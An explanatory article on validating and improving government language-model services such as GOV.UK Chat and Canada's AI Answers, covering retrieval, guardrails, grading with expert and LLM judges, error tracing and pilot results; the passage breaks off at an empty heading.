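# Fine-tuning and guardrails for a government language model before it carries real stakes

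## What is a government language model, and what is its validation phase?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the program predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. A government language model is a system, built around such a program, that a public body runs to answer citizens' questions or help its officials do their work. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes one in Portugal, an assistant that opened on the gov.pt portal in January 2025 and covers more than 2,300 public services. In the United Kingdom, the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, formally launched GOV.UK Chat in its phone app in May 2026.

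These systems make mistakes, and their developers try to find as many as possible early. During the validation phase, a team tests and changes a system while its errors have little or no effect on anyone's rights, money or safety. The phase ends when the system carries real stakes, meaning that people or officials act on its output and an error can harm someone.

### One question about childcare

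The UK government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, lists "What free childcare am I entitled to?" among the questions that GOV.UK Chat should handle. The answer depends on facts that the parent hasn't given. Under the rules in the GOV.UK guide *Free Childcare for Working Parents* as of August 2026, working parents in England can get 30 free hours a week, for 38 weeks of the year, for a child aged nine months to four years. Each parent aged 21 or over must usually expect to earn at least £2,643.68 in the three months after applying, and neither may expect to earn more than £100,000 in the tax year. A family that doesn't meet these conditions can still get 15 hours a week for a three- or four-year-old. A good answer therefore has to set out these conditions, and it should also mention the deadline for applying.

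If the parent asked the base model directly, meaning the language model as its supplier delivers it, the answer would come from whatever the weights retained of training text that ends at a certain date. An older version of the same guide, *Get free childcare if you're working*, listed only 15 hours for children under three, rising to 30 from September 2025. A model trained mostly on text from before the change could easily give the old figure in a fluent, confident sentence. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact reported faults of this kind in general-purpose chatbots. It asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 questions by hand. Some models presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four, either of which would spoil the childcare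 answer.

GOV.UK Chat combines the base model with other components. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how the system handles a question. Software first searches the text for patterns such as an email address, a phone number or a 16-digit card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. This check is an input guardrail. A guardrail is any check outside the answering model that can block, replace or redirect a question or an answer. The childcare question contains no personal data, so it passes. A language model then sorts it into a category, which determines what kind of response the system attempts.

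The system then searches for relevant GOV.UK passages. A separate program, called an embedding model, converts the question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The team has already converted about 100,000 GOV.UK pages this way, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. The search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. For the parent, these should be the passages on hours, income and deadlines. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index, so answers can reflect the change from 15 hours to 30 without anyone modifying the model.

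The base model now receives the question, the passages and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In GOV.UK Chat, the model is instructed to disregard what it learned in training and use only GOV.UK content. But it still uses its trained weights to produce every word, so its training can influence the answer despite the instruction. In the comments under Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), lead data scientist Matthew Gregory claimed only that prompting made an earlier version rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

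In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a chosen set of documents and the model answers from them. The choice of documents matters a great deal. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested an Icelandic service on European Union affairs before its relaunch, running 287 questions once against the service's own vetted articles and once against the open web. Expert reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-based answers they reviewed. They flagged the vetted articles far less often, and only for being out of date, because nobody had updated them since 2013. RAG moves part of the accuracy problem out of the model and into the documents, which an editor can correct.

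Before the parent sees the draft answer, a language model checks it for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. This check is called an output guardrail. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that one of the consumer organisation's writers asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and, on the third attempt, got a message that the response had not met the service's content guidelines. If the childcare answer passes, the parent sees it with links to the pages it draws on and a reminder to check them.

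Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on chosen examples, such as a few thousand childcare questions with approved answers, and it changes the model's weights. This route does not use fine-tuning. Gregory said the first experiment involved no training or fine-tuning, and DSIT says the same about the 2025 version.

### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, "validation" usually refers to a portion of the data. Developers divide their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the model's weights, a validation set, which they use to compare candidate versions and pick settings, and a test set, which they leave alone until the end. They hold back the test set because a system tends to score too well on questions that guided its design. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, built 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK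 pages, published most of them and kept one part private as a hold-out.

The validation phase is a period of time, and a team goes through one even if it trains nothing. The phase can still involve a validation set. The GOV.UK Chat team, for example, tests and improves its system using sets of questions with ideal answers, which serve as a validation set even though no weights change. A held-out set would have to be separate, made up of test questions that the developers did not use when making changes.

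GOV.UK Chat's long validation phase began with a 2023 experiment in five steps of a couple of weeks each. The first three steps stayed inside government and included red teaming, in which colleagues deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users tried the fourth version, and the Government Digital Service then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. A web pilot followed in 2024, then a four-week trial in the app for at most 2,000 users. The system opened to everyone with the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May.

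The validation phase ended before the launch. The system carried real stakes from 26 March at the latest, because the 7,800 people in the quiet opening could act on what they read. Some of the users invited before them probably had real questions too. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guidance, still describes the tool as experimental, but that does not mean the validation phase continues.

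### What an error costs

Stakes rise in steps, according to who relies on the output.

| Step | Who relies on the output | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Nobody outside the team and its testers | Staff time |
| Invited users | A limited group who know that it is a trial | The losses of a public service, for fewer people |
| Public information service | Anyone who asks | A missed deadline, an unclaimed benefit, a tax penalty |
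| Assistance to an official | The official, and a member of the public who may never see the output | Wrong advice or a wrong case note with an official's authority behind it |
| Decision about a person | The person concerned | A payment or permission wrongly refused, until someone reverses it |

The childcare question is an example of the middle row. Solihull Council's *Funded childcare for under fives* warns parents to apply by 31 August for a funded place in the September term, because after that date the code they give the nursery will not be valid until the following term. An answer that omits the deadline or gets it wrong could leave a working family with a one-year-old without a term of funded care, roughly a third of the year's 1,140 hours. Tax errors can do similar harm. Rees, in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation*, describes AI-generated summaries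 that gave businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax in 2026. The tax authority, HMRC, traced the error to a website that others had copied. Such mistakes could have led to penalties, though Rees names no business that paid one.

Many such losses go unnoticed. Majithia and colleagues call the harm from a wrong answer to a citizen "likely invisible", because a parent who reads "15 hours" and claims 15 sees no reason to complain. Omissions are even harder to notice. When Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income, the answer was correct but left out that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses.

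GOV.UK Chat goes no further than the middle row, because DSIT states that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions. The losses in the two rows below it are inferred from who acts on the output. In those rows, the person who bears the loss is not the person who read the answer, and so has no source links to check. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls for stricter human oversight, logging and external audit in higher-risk uses. A tool's row is only a rough guide to the stakes, because one public chatbot can receive a question about a form's name and another about a pension within the same minute.

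### Why governments have it harder

A wrong answer from a public body does not change the rule it misstates. Which? explains that someone who acts on a mistaken answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a fine. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on the advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. People have a claim to correct information about their obligations and entitlements, and they bear the consequences when they do not get it.

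Einarsson and colleagues observe that citizens often have little choice but to use a public service, and that their trust in its information rests on their trust in the institution. British parents can still choose another channel, such as GOV.UK's ordinary pages, its search or the telephone helplines, but they cannot get the government's childcare scheme from another provider. A public body also cannot restrict itself to the users it finds easy to serve.

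An official name can lead users to trust a model's answers too much. In the 2023 experiment, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, in a survey with 157 responses. The Government Digital Service also found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they associated the GOV.UK brand with credibility and a duty of care. The report doesn't give the number of users who did this, so it shows that misplaced trust occurs but not how common it is. The system did present a few false statements as fact. GOV.UK earned its reputation with pages that people wrote and checked, and generated answers don't go through the same process.

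The team responded through the design of the app. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes three opening screens, one of which tells users that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. The same post records feedback that the tool felt more capable than people had expected of a government chatbot, which may well weaken the warning's effect. It reports no measurement of whether the warning changes how much users trust an answer or how often they open the links. The consumer group Which? considers it unlikely that anyone could use a chatbot error to overturn a penalty, because the app repeatedly tells users to double-check.

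People already put such questions to general chatbots, which have the faults that Full Fact found, so the public would still get wrong answers without an official service. If governments stayed out of this altogether, as one reader argued they should in the comments under the 2024 post, their names would not be on those answers, which has some value given the finding on misplaced trust.

### Buying, adapting or building the model

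How much a team can correct during the validation phase depends on how it obtained the model. Lu and colleagues arrange the options by cost and control. The cheapest start is to pay a supplier for each use over the internet. The team then writes the system prompt, chooses the documents and adds guardrails, while the supplier keeps the weights and may alter or withdraw the model. In a private deployment, the supplier still keeps the weights, but the team gets a more stable version and the data stays in a controlled environment. GOV.UK Chat, for example, runs a model from the American company Anthropic inside GOV.UK's own account on Amazon's cloud. Lu and colleagues count RAG with a purchased model as a hybrid, because the government owns the document store but rents the model.

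A government can also adapt an existing model, either by licensing a commercial base model and fine-tuning it in a secure environment or by further training a model whose weights are public. This can correct behaviour that no prompt will change, but it may also damage something that worked. Building a model from scratch adds control over the original training data but takes far more computing. In figures that Lu and colleagues collected, adapting one 70-billion-parameter model in Singapore's SEA-LION family took about 76,000 hours of processor time, while training Switzerland's Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million. The chips differ somewhat, and the true totals are probably higher because published figures often cover only the final training run.

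Supporters of building a model domestically want to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, which can raise prices or suspend the service, and whose choices influence how citizens hear about sensitive matters. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* uses Portugal's assistant, which a large technology company supplies, as its comparison and argues that a country could build an equally capable system itself. But owning the model would not have settled the childcare question, because a home-built model's weights also go out of date. The team would still need the search, the documents and the checks.

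Governments probably buy models more often than the public record suggests, since they disclose these contracts less often than they announce national models. A team that buys a model and leaves its weights unchanged produces no evidence about fine-tuning, and most of that evidence comes from research laboratories. Buyers also have to expect the model behind their service to change. Lu and colleagues note that the big suppliers replace or retire versions within months to about a year. GOV.UK Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in its first experiment and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by October 2025. Error rates measured on the first model can't be assumed to apply to the second without repeating the tests.

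## How are the model's errors found and traced to their causes?

To find errors, a team writes test questions with ideal answers, runs the system on the questions and grades its output. The team then reads the failures and assigns each one a cause. The grades show how often the system fails, but the team needs the causes to know what to change.

The Government Digital Service has published its software for the early steps. *govuk-chat-evaluation* runs GOV.UK Chat on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. It tests one component at a time. The expected output is the correct category for the component that sorts questions, and an ideal answer for the component that writes answers. Testing only the whole system would show that the childcare answer was wrong, but not which component had failed.

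Evaluators need to keep their ideal answers up to date. An answer written before September 2025 would give 15 free childcare hours for a one-year-old, and a grader who relied on it would now mark the correct figure of 30 as an error. Evaluators also need to keep ideal answers out of the system they are testing. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), technical adviser Ryan Hyma explains that AI Answers, a chatbot on trial for Canada's federal website, draws on expert-validated "golden answers". This probably helps users, but a question can't serve as a held-out test if its golden answer is already in the system.

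### What counts as a good answer

The GOV.UK Chat team grades against six criteria, which it defines in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The childcare failures in the table are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a childcare answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The response strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | It adds a figure that the model retained from training |
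| Relevance and answer rate | The response addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains Child Benefit instead, or refuses |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact checks out against GOV.UK | It gives 15 hours where the page gives 30 |
| Factual completeness | All necessary details are there | It leaves out the upper income limit |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It gives 30 hours on one run and 15 on the next |
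| Reputational safety | The system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | It offers an opinion on childcare policy |

An answer can meet one criterion and fail another. A correct figure from the model's training is accurate but not grounded. An answer that repeats an outdated GOV.UK page is grounded, and it also passes the accuracy check because the team checks facts against GOV.UK. The grader has to know the current rule to catch that error.

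Two governments can also mean different things by "accurate". The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives a latest accuracy score of 90%, but assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. The answers that fail are often partial ones. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reported 95% accuracy for AI Answers in its second trial, but its graders judged only 80.5% of answers fully correct and useful. Another 14.5% or so counted as accurate despite some shortcoming. The two scores therefore don't show that the Canadian system makes half as many errors.

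### Factual precision and factual recall

Factual precision is the share of the answer's claims that the ideal answer supports, and factual recall is the share of the ideal answer's facts that the answer contains. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the documentation for a widely used scoring tool, describes how a language model can compute both by splitting the two texts into single claims and checking which claims in one follow from the other.

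Suppose the ideal answer for a couple, both over 21, contains five facts:

1. The family can get 30 free hours a week.
2. The hours cover 38 weeks of the year.
3. The child must be between nine months and four years old.
4. Each parent must usually expect to earn at least £2,643.68 in the next three months.
5. Neither parent may expect to earn more than £100,000 in the tax year.

The system's answer gives the first four and omits the fifth, which is the exception for high earners. It makes four claims, all of them correct:

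$$\text{precision} = \frac{4}{4} = 1 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

A parent earning £110,000 would wrongly conclude from this answer that the family qualifies. The answer's precision is unaffected because every sentence is true. Recall falls, but it would fall by the same amount if the answer had left out the 38 weeks, which would mislead far fewer people about whether they can claim at all. To catch such omissions, a team can mark some facts as essential and fail any answer that lacks one.

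Many evaluations combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is 0.89, which is fairly high even though the answer could lead someone to file an application that will be rejected.

### Expert graders and LLM judges

Experts can recognise errors that nobody foresaw when writing the ideal answer, and they may know that the official page itself is wrong, but they are slow. Users of the web pilot asked GOV.UK Chat 23,838 questions, and the Government Digital Service scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, fewer than one in twenty. Canada spread the work more widely. FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), a conference abstract about AI Answers, reports that experts from 15 departments graded at least 30% of the answers across four trials with over 8,000 questions.

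An LLM judge is a language model used to grade another model's answers. It can regrade a whole test set after every change, which would be too much work for a department's experts. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer's blog post, describes an automatic method that takes less computing. It scores how similar an answer is to the reference by comparing their embeddings, the kind of number lists GOV.UK Chat uses for search. This score would probably miss an error in the childcare answer, since replacing "30 hours" with "15 hours" barely changes what the text is about.

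The meaning of a judge's score depends on the scoring rule. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), a GitHub code change by a developer on the GOV.UK Chat project, sets out one such rule. The judge lists the facts in the retrieved passages, lists the claims in the answer, and gives each claim a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). The score is the share of claims that did not get a "no". A detail that the passages neither support nor contradict therefore counts in the answer's favour, even though groundedness requires the answer to strictly follow the retrieved content.

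In a sample run from the same discussion, someone asked how to apply for a passport, and the judge received no passages. It returned "idk" for every claim, gave the answer a perfect 1.0 and explained that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". After the team had merged the code, a colleague found that the test command was looking for the passages in a database where it had never saved them. The colleague tried another question with and without the fault, and the score was 1.0 both times. The fault could not be detected from the score alone, and the colleague found it only by examining what the judge had received. The discussion does not connect the fault to the published accuracy figures.

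### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on a judge, a team has experts and the judge grade the same answers separately. The simplest comparison is the agreement rate, the share of answers that get the same grade from both. This rate can make a judge look much better than it is when most answers are good.

Suppose the experts fail 10 of 100 answers. The judge fails 4 of those 10, along with 4 answers the experts passed. The judge and the experts both pass 86 answers and both fail 4, so they agree on 90%. But a judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts on 90%.

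Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the experts and the judge each assigned passes and fails at random, in the same proportions as before. The experts pass 90% and the judge passes 92%, so by chance both would pass 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of answers and both would fail 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%. Adding these gives a $p_e$ of 0.836, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that passes everything scores 0. Kappa doesn't show that this judge missed six of the ten wrong answers, which is what matters most to a public service. Having two experts grade the same sample also helps, because a low kappa may only mean that the experts disagree with each other about what a good answer is.

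Neither the British nor the Canadian account of the pilots gives an agreement rate or a kappa for its judges. The omission matters somewhat for the Canadian accuracy figure in the third trial, because automatic grading covered 174 of the 1,155 answers.

Majithia and colleagues compared their judge with people and found that language models generally produced two or three more items than human annotators when splitting a text into facts. This matters less if the same model splits both texts. A more awkward problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Their judge, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the eleven models under test and had the third-highest average, ahead of several much larger models. They warn that its score may be inflated, but note that researchers dispute how general the bias is. GOV.UK Chat's faithfulness judge avoids the most direct form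 of this risk because it runs on an OpenAI model and grades answers from an Anthropic model.

### The Open Data Institute's test of eleven models

This comparison is part of a larger study that the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, published in 2026. The study is the most extensive public test of language models on British government questions in the literature discussed here, and it covers every step up to the grading.

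The researchers collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a model from the Chinese company Alibaba write questions and ideal answers from them. They had it imitate the style of real forum posts, since generated questions tend to be tidier than the ones people ask. Each question came with an invented person of a certain age, income and region. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs twice. Seven models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and several with public weights, answered 7,355 of the 22,066 resulting questions, and four ChatGPT models answered 500. None of the models could search GOV.UK, so the results describe the models alone and not a RAG system such as GOV.UK Chat.

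When the models saw no sample answers, their average scores on a variant of F1 ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Every model's median was higher than its average because a minority of very poor answers pulled the average down. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions. The Open Data Institute gives examples of wrong answers that could have cost people money or wasted their time. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order. When asked about a small charity's tax deadline, Qwen3-32B gave the standard date without asking for the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

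A weakness in the scoring makes the averages less reliable. The recall part divides the number of supported claims by the number of facts in the ideal answer and caps the result at 1, without checking which facts the answer covers. In the earlier example, if the judge splits the child's age range into a lower and an upper limit, the answer has five supported claims against five facts and scores 1, even though it omits the income limit.

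The judge may also have been lenient. On average, Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims than the ideal answer had facts. An ideal answer averaged about 500 characters, enough for perhaps ten facts, which would put the model's answer at about 27 claims. For that answer to reach the model's average score of 0.87, the judge would have to accept at least 21 of those claims, about twice the number of facts in the ideal answer. Some claims could have restated the same fact, but human checkers rarely found overlapping claims. Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between the judge and people on whether a fact was supported, but they don't give an agreement rate. Calculations from averages can't prove that the judge was lenient, but they are a reason to treat the scores as a rough ranking rather than as the share of questions a model gets right.

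The same weakness complicates one of the study's main conclusions. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers, six of the eleven wrote shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute infers that models asked to say less draw on the wider web instead of concentrating on government sources. But the test did not record where any claim came from. A shorter answer also has fewer supported claims to offset a missing fact, which alone could lower its score.

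### From a failure to its cause

A base model leaves little to trace, since everything it states comes from the question, the instructions and the weights. In a RAG system, the fault can lie at several points. According to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 record, GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and details of the individual model responses for 12 months. Staff can use this data to follow a failed question through the system.

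The person reviewing a failure first checks whether the question contained enough information to determine an answer. If it didn't, the cause is an ambiguous question, as with the charity whose legal form was not stated. The Government Digital Service found that the few false statements presented as fact in the 2023 experiment came mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. During the later web pilot, some people who phrased a question unclearly got no answer.

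If the question is clear, the reader looks for the answer on the website by hand. The page may be missing, outdated or unclear. During grading in Canada, Employment and Social Development Canada found old instructions for submitting forms and a gap in its guidance on employees' records of employment, while the Treasury Board Secretariat found instructions that were not in plain language. A model that repeats a bad page has done what its developers asked, so rewriting its prompt would waste effort.

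If the page is sound, the reader next checks whether the search returned the right passage, by supplying that passage manually and running the question again. A correct answer suggests the search was at fault. If the model already had the right passage and still answered wrongly, it misread the passage. GOV.UK pages are easy to misread because they include conditions for age, nationality or income that apply only to some people.

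A wrong refusal occurs when the system declines to answer a question that the website covers. The cause can be the component that sorts questions, the answering model or a guardrail, and the log should show which. Accuracy scores can leave out these cases. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, and both figures describe similar questions, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

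Some failures have more than one cause. A simple convention is to record the earliest cause, fix it and run the question again, since a search fault can hide a misreading that would have happened anyway. Other failures are hard to explain. The Canada.ca Experience Office found that follow-up questions in a conversation were 2% more likely to contain errors and was still investigating why.

### Setting priorities from 100 failures

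In the following invented example, a team has graded the model's answers to a random sample of real questions, collected the first 100 failures and assigned each a main cause. It has also marked as serious every failure that could make the user lose money or miss a deadline.

| Cause | Failures | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage retrieved | 33 | 8 |
| Question ambiguous | 20 | 5 |
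| Source page missing, outdated or unclear | 17 | 10 |
| Wrong refusal | 14 | 2 |
| Passage misread | 11 | 9 |
| Unexplained | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |

The search caused the most failures, so the team should reread those 33 cases for a common pattern. If the search returned guidance for the wrong nation in 20 of them, one change might remove a fifth of all the failures. GOV.UK Chat's developers have to look for such patterns because the Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at single questions.

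The causes rank differently by serious failures, shown in the last column, than by total failures. Misreadings are the smallest group with a known cause, so a team that went by the totals would leave them until last. But nine of the eleven are serious, perhaps because the model keeps dropping exceptions like the £100,000 limit. Source pages account for the largest number of serious failures, though with numbers this small, a lead of one or two could easily be due to chance.

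The random sample matters because a batch built from complaints would probably contain many refusals, which users notice, and hardly any misreadings. The 17 source-page failures go to the departments that own the pages and require no change to the chatbot. Several of Canada's departments began correcting their pages as a result of the trials.

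## Which part of the system is changed to correct an error?

After sorting the system's failures by cause, a team can choose among six kinds of change. The table lists them in rough order of cost, with invented childcare examples.

| Change | Errors it can correct | Childcare example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the source page | Missing, outdated or unclear guidance | The department updates a page that still gives 15 hours |
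| Improve retrieval | The search misses the right passage | The current guide now ranks above an old announcement |
| Route or clarify the question | Ambiguous questions and some wrong refusals | The system asks how old the child is |
| Rewrite the system prompt | Misreadings, omissions, wrong tone or format | A new instruction requires every condition that excludes someone |
| Replace the base model | Misreadings that persist under better prompts | A stronger model stops dropping the £100,000 limit |
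| Fine-tune the base model | Persistent faults in style, format or sorting | Training examples accustom the model to short answers in GOV.UK style |

Correcting an error includes the work of retesting. Someone can retype a system prompt in minutes, while a better search may take weeks to build. But the prompt affects every answer, so after changing it the team has to grade answers on all subjects again. A corrected page affects only questions about that page's subject. A change to the search also affects every question, but it takes less work to test. If the team has recorded which passage answers each test question, software can count how often the search finds it, without anyone grading answers.

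### What each change involves

Correcting a page also helps people who never use the chatbot. The chatbot's developers usually can't correct the page themselves because another department owns it. Canada partly solved this by having departments grade answers about their own subjects. The Canada.ca Experience Office reports that all four partner departments in its third trial found faults in their own content this way.

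The Government Digital Service describes two changes to retrieval that favour current, authoritative pages. The team filters GOV.UK content by its metadata, the descriptive labels attached to each page, and re-ranks search results by document type, using weights that content specialists helped to set. The team has not published its weights or formula, so the numbers in this example of how re-ranking could work are invented. An old announcement about childcare has a similarity score of 0.82, and the current guide has 0.78. If announcements carry a weight of 0.8 and guides a weight of 1, multiplying each score by its weight gives 0.66 for the announcement and 0.78 for the guide, so the guide comes first.

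AI Answers has no such index. It searches government websites when a question arrives and downloads the pages it needs. Riehl's *Inside Ottawa’s cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk* reports that Michael Karlin of the Canadian Digital Service gave upkeep as the reason. The federal government has more than 10 million web pages, and Karlin said that several people would have to curate an index constantly. He reserves the term RAG for systems with a curated index, although AI Answers also answers from retrieved pages. GOV.UK's index updates automatically, which avoids much of that work.

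Some questions need to be improved before any search can succeed. In June 2025, 12% of the questions to AI Answers were only one or two words long, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). In July the team blocked very short questions, explained to users how to ask better ones and offered them an ordinary search instead. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260, because longer questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. The lower limit probably excludes some legitimate questions, since a parent with complicated circumstances could easily need more than 260 characters.

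The system prompt is the place to correct misreadings and omissions. GOV.UK Chat's developers added chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They also began giving the model each passage with its page description and headings. A sentence about a 15-hour entitlement is easy to misread without the heading that shows who it covers. Where GOV.UK has no complete answer, the system now gives a partial one and directs the user to the nearest guidance. The Government Digital Service says this work significantly improved accuracy and completeness but gives no figure.

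Replacing the base model can reduce misreadings on every subject at once. It can also make some correct answers wrong, because the team wrote its prompts for the old model. In the comments under the Government Digital Service's March 2026 post, lead product manager Sam Dub says the team tested a range of models, including open-source ones, and chose the most accurate that answered within an acceptable time.

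### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

The two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat illustrate several of these changes. For the web pilot, the team recruited 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. The team graded answers by hand, ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, and had 15 people keep diaries of their use for a week.

After unclear questions went unanswered in the web pilot, the team had the system ask a clarifying question whenever a user's question was ambiguous. The Government Digital Service reported an 88% answer rate in March 2026 but gives no earlier figure for comparison, so the effect of the clarifying questions is unknown.

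The second pilot took place inside the GOV.UK app in 2025. The team gave a test version of the app to 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Reviewers checked the answers to 1,338 questions that fell within the system's scope. The analysis of a follow-up survey covered only 45 responses from app users. Of these, 73% (probably 33 people) found the tool useful and 64% (probably 29) were satisfied with it.

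Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The team put accuracy first, and the newest models were more powerful but slower. Satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers in a study with 144 participants. The team could show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. But the output guardrail checks the answer before the user sees any of it, so the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails first.

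Over the whole period, the accuracy score rose from 76%, the team's earliest benchmark, to 90%, a large improvement for a service that covers everything from visas to tax. The gain cannot be credited to any one change, because the team altered the source data, the search, the question routing and the prompt, and also replaced the base model. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, but it does not name the model behind the 76%.

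A team can separate such effects by running the same test questions on mixed versions of the system. Suppose the old version scores 76%, replacing only the model raises that to 84%, replacing only the search and prompt raises it to 83%, and replacing all three raises it to 90%. The new model then adds 8 points with the old search and prompt, but 7 points with the new ones. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because the changes fix some of the same errors. The British team may have run comparisons like this, since it says it measures every change, but it has not published results for any individual change.

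### The Canadian trials of AI Answers

The Canadian team published results after each of three trials.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18–26 June and 15–25 July 2025 | 22 October – 7 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 – 9 January 2026 |
| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Questions graded | 800, or 13% | 994 (35%) | 1,155 (36%) |
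| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | Not published |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The first trial's sample is given as both 800 questions and 13% of that trial's questions, but 13% would be about 230 questions, and 800 would be 45%. The lower number fits the rest of the record better, because adding it to the samples from the other two trials gives 30% of all 7,851 questions, the overall share that the Canada.ca Experience Office reports.

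Between the first two trials, accuracy rose by only one point, while the share of fully correct answers rose by 14.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from answers that had been acceptable but flawed. Between those trials, the team changed its search to turn each user's question into a shorter query. A new model probably does not explain the improvement, because the team names the same base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in its report on the first trial and in its later account of all three. However, the questions also changed. The team invited people to the first trial from a sign-in page, while the second drew on a wider set of pages and topics, which may have been easier or harder to answer questions about.

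Positive feedback fell while accuracy rose. The Canadian office points to the more complex topics in the third trial as an explanation. An accurate answer can also disappoint users for reasons that an accuracy score doesn't measure. When graders in that trial asked for improvements, it was most often because a link led to a general topic page when the user needed a specific one.

In the first trial, the system had been less accurate for people who asked in languages other than English and French, so the developers also had it translate their questions into English before searching. In the second trial, graders scored 94 answers in 22 such languages, and the scores were distributed much like those for English and French. Product manager Gil Côté says in the Canada School of Public Service video that the system now translates even French questions into English, because models handle English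 more accurately. *Evaluating and mitigating LLM performance disparities on French and English text generation* supports this reasoning. In its test of three models on 104 paired queries about Canadian safety and regulations, human annotators found the French answers less accurate. Machine translation can reduce the gap, although the researchers warn that it may not always be an acceptable solution.

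The AI Answers team had an unplanned test of a quick prompt change when Canada's government announced Budget 2025 on 4 November, during the second trial. AI Answers uses separate prompts for ten departments and agencies, and the team added a prompt for the finance department within the hour. It then tried out questions and adjusted the web addresses as soon as the budget pages appeared. The Canada.ca Experience Office reports that every public question about the announcement got a clear and accurate answer, but doesn't say how many questions there were. It also didn't run the system without the new prompt, and AI Answers might have found the new pages anyway.

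Côté also says ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of questions that people often ask on Canada.ca. He doesn't give the version or the number of questions, so the figure only roughly indicates how much the surrounding system adds.

There may have been a fourth trial. The FWD50 conference abstract reports four trials and more than 8,000 questions, slightly more than the total for the three published trials. In February 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) told its web teams that it expected AI Answers to launch in the 2026–27 financial year, which ends in March 2027. Côté had planned a pilot first. The published results describe a wider roll-out in 2026 only as an aim.

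### When a better prompt makes answers worse

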